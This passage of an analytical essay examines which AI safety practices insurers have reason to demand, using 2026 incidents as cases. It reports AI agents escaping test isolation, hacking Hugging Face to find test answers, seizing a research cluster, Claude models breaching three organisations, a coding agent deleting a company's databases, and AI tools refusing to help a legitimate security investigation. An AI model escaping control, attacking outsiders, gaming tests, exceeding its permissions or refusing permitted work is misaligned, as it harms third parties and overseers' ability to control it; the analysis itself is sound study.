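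AI is hardest to compare with these cases on the cost of the fix. Hyundai and Kia knew that an immobiliser would stop most of the thefts, because other manufacturers had fitted them for years. No comparable part stops a model from inventing a refund policy, and a developer might spend heavily and only make the error rarer. If customers' insurers could agree on one request to developers, releasing updates in stages would be among the cheapest to grant. CrowdStrike adopted the practice within weeks, it doesn't require a new model, and it would directly reduce the correlated losses that insurers fear most.

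## Which safety practices customers' insurers have reason to care about

Insurers would welcome staged releases because a single bad update could bring them many claims at once. Many of a developer's other precautions would save them little or nothing. A developer that did whatever its customers' insurers asked would adopt practices that reduce the claims those insurers pay, and these may not be the practices that prevent the most harm.

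### How the practices compare

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 2,000 retailers whose agents' false promises lead to 40 claims a year, averaging $50,000 each. If the developer halved those errors, the insurer would save $1 million a year.

The same developer could instead secure its model against a theft that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion of harm. This would prevent an expected $10 million of harm a year. But if only 0.1% of that harm led to claims on this insurer's policies, the insurer would save $10,000 a year. Reducing errors would therefore be worth a hundred times more to the insurer than securing the model, even though securing the model would prevent ten times as much harm.

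The table sorts developers' main safety practices by the claims they could prevent.

| Practice | Claims on deployers' policies that it could prevent | Interest of customers' insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false outputs | Invented refunds, bad advice, defamation | Strong |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Leaked data, fraudulent payments | Strong |
| Permission controls for agents | Deleted records, unauthorised purchases | Strong, if the policy covers an agent's own mistakes |
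| Logs of what an agent did | Few, but investigations and disputes become cheaper | Moderate |
| Notice and staged release of model changes | Many claims at once after a bad update | Strong, unless the policy excludes model failures |
| Security of model weights | Attacks by criminals who use a stolen model | Weak |
| Tests for weapons-related ability | Almost none | Almost none |
| Containment during training and internal use | Lost business, if an escaped agent disrupts the developer's service | Weak |

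An accident in April 2026 shows why permission controls matter to deployers. A coding agent deleted the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent's access token had too many permissions. PocketOS could have restricted the token, but a developer could also build its coding agents to ask a person before permanently deleting anything.

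An insurer would care about this only if it had to pay for such accidents. Insurers generally write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, but this agent used valid credentials. Even a policy that names AI may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Anybody who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Thieves might use it to attack businesses, whose cyber insurers would have to pay. But a retailer that switches from OpenAI's model to Google's is no safer from a stolen OpenAI model, because the thieves can attack it whichever model it uses. Its insurer therefore has no reason to charge it less for switching, even if Google guards its weights better.

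Tests for weapons-related ability measure things like how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A retailer's agent doesn't need that ability, and its vendor can satisfy AIUC-1's rule on catastrophic misuse by blocking requests unrelated to shopping. The insurer would therefore gain almost nothing from testing the underlying model for that ability.

Some precautions against misuse make insured losses more expensive. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack by AI agents in July 2026, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attackers' code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Cyber insurers commonly pay for such investigations,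 so they might ask a developer to loosen its filters for security staff. The developer would then need another way to keep criminals from using the same exception.

Research into how models reach their answers could help with both insurance and safety. Hunton found that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Read literally, this exclusion might apply to any frontier model, so deployers with such a policy have a reason to want better explanations of how models work. The same research might help a developer notice that a model was hiding something during a safety test.

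### What insurers had at stake in the attacks of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began in July during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Rosanes's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that about 700 agents took part.

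OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, which left the models with internet access although their instructions said they had none. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

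No deployer was using these models when they attacked, OpenAI's products kept working, and neither company reported any loss of customers' data. Even an insurer that covered all of OpenAI's customers and knew exactly how OpenAI ran its tests would apparently have had no claims to pay. This fits Trout's view that market pressure does least to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders.

The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. If they had reached and damaged the systems that serve customers, thousands of businesses could have lost their AI tools at once. Some policies pay for business lost when a supplier fails, so customers' insurers might have faced claims, and they have some reason to want better containment. But Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for losses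 that a single model causes at many organisations. Such an exclusion could remove the insurers' reason to care about containment.

The victims' own insurers had more at stake, though lawyers and journalists disagree about whether those insurers would have to pay. Stewarts argues that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, and could pay for the investigation, data recovery and lost business. Rosanes argues that most policies require a human attacker. Stewarts' reading seems closer to what insurers intend, since QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that AI causes.

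Hugging Face may have had little to claim. Reuters wrote in August that no damage from the incidents had been reported, and Rosanes found no public record of a claim.

If an insurer paid a claim, it could try to recover the money from OpenAI through subrogation. The liability caps in OpenAI's customer contracts would not protect OpenAI unless Hugging Face had signed a contract that covered the attack. The insurer would probably have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI has published facts that might help the insurer do so. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, though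 by then the company had used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring.

A victim's insurer can put pressure on the developer more directly than a customer's insurer can, by suing it. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the developer a reason to improve containment, which customers' insurers mostly ignore. But the insurer can sue only after paying a claim, and a policyholder that wants good relations with the developer may prefer not to file one.

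Hugging Face preferred good relations with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power, which researchers could use to develop better defences. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his CNN interview, reports that the company has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire for a long lawsuit.

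An advocacy group sued OpenAI instead. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The companies that Anthropic's AI hacked have been quieter. The Record asked Anthropic whether any of them might sue and got no answer (*Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*).

### Why the companies responded

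Both developers made expensive changes within weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and moved staff to security and safety work. It also began isolating its test computers more thoroughly and monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem.

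OpenAI attributes its changes to the attack and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. Neither company mentions its own insurer or a customer's in describing its changes. A company might keep a conversation with its insurer private, and both had reason to present their response as voluntary. OpenAI was also under legal pressure, since Alabama's attorney general had begun to look into the attack. But the order of events is easy to explain without insurers, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

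The advice that insurers received afterwards would not have led them to examine OpenAI's test computers either. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that they ask policyholders who is accountable for each AI system, what the system can access, what the company's written rules forbid, and whether staff use AI tools without permission. A retailer could answer all four questions well even if its AI developer's next model escaped from a test.

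### Developers' own insurers, investors and directors

Developers also deal directly with insurers when they buy their own policies. According to Hindustan Times, they hold the usual corporate cover, such as general liability and cyber insurance. But specialist insurers estimate that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. For a $10 billion liability, Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models would pay at most $50 million, or 0.5%, and OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 3%. A developer that rejected an insurer's conditions would therefore lose very little protection.

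A developer's cyber and errors-and-omissions policies might not cover an attack by an escaped agent. Stewarts explains that the cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on other companies. The errors-and-omissions policy generally requires a claim that the developer itself did something wrong. Insurers might also cite exclusions for intentional acts. Stewarts says a policyholder should start by arguing that an agent's attack isn't intentional wrongdoing by the company, because intent is a state of the human mind.

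The payout could also depend on how a court counts the attacks. Suppose a developer's agents break into 20 companies and each company loses $900,000, for a total of $18 million. For each event, the developer's policy covers up to $10 million after a $1 million deductible. If the court treats the break-ins as one event, the insurer pays the full $10 million. If it treats them as 20 events, the insurer pays nothing because each loss is smaller than the deductible.

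Anthropic warned about such gaps in the registration statement for its stock market listing. It said its insurance might not be enough for claims from misuse by others, its models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also doubted that insurers could cover a catastrophe and said it might be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms "or at all", National Law Review reports.

These warnings show that a developer can keep releasing models without catastrophe cover. Oil tankers could not operate without insurance, because terminals turned uninsured ships away. The warnings don't prove that Anthropic tried to buy catastrophe cover and failed, since companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of.

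Anthropic also told investors that its contractual protections might be insufficient. The three organisations its models attacked, for example, may not have agreed to any liability cap.

Investors could demand more safety work before they buy shares, but they have shown little sign of reluctance. Hunton cites reports that orders for Anthropic's shares were about six times the number available. After the listing, investors will have little say. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose five members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the directors. The trust could make Anthropic spend more on safety than its shareholders wanted, but insurers have no role in choosing those directors.

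A small policy may still be useful as evidence to investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialist policies to the major developers partly to reassure nervous investors and regulators in this way. The insurer often bases its decision on simulations that measure the model's error rate. These simulations would be more useful to a buyer worried about a chatbot inventing refunds than to one worried about an agent escaping from a laboratory.

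Directors have a more personal reason to care about insurance, because their policy protects them if someone sues them for mismanagement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary agreement on internal controls that several developers signed with the White House. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, he said, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny the directors cover. Directors who knew this would have a strong reason to fix the problem. They might also prefer that nobody put the problem in writing, which Schwarcz and Wolff also found in investigations of cyberattacks.

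### Whether more reliable models are also safer

Customers' insurers might unintentionally help prevent catastrophes if the methods that make a model reliable also make it safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument about customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires such models too.

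OpenAI's investigation gives this argument some support. Its agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, accepted instructions from other agents and used access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task can't be done, to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions. A deployer's insurer would want all three. An agent that stays within its permissions is less likely to delete a company's databases, and one that distrusts unauthorised instructions is harder to trick into leaking customers' data.

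The safeguards developers supply to customers would also have helped. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did.

But these safeguards already existed, and neither developer was using them in the tests that went wrong. A customer's insurer could insist on better safeguards in every product it covers and still have no reason to ask what a developer switches off in its own tests. Developers have good reason to switch some safeguards off, because they need to know what a model could do without them. They then have to rely on containment, which does little to improve the retailer's agent.

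The two goals also require different levels of reliability. In Anthropic's review, six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at three organisations. An insurer might be pleased with an agent that invented a refund policy that rarely. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulated copy of one of the incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Such an improvement would reduce an insurer's claims in proportion, but a developer can't rely on it to prevent a disaster that a single failure could cause.

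Some of what customers want may increase the danger. A business will pay more for an agent that persists with a difficult task, but OpenAI found that the agents that worked hardest at their tasks were mainly responsible for the attack. Training an agent to recognise when to stop would reduce this conflict. Work on reliability does much less for the security of model weights and for tests of weapons-related ability, since a thief can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

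Developers also have to divide their money and computing power between these kinds of work. Anthropic told investors that safety work is expensive, has unclear returns and competes with other needs for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. If customers' insurers persuaded a developer to work harder on preventing invented refunds, it might pay for that work with extra sales from a more reliable model. Or it might take computing power from its other safety work, leaving less for the precautions that those insurers have little reason to request.
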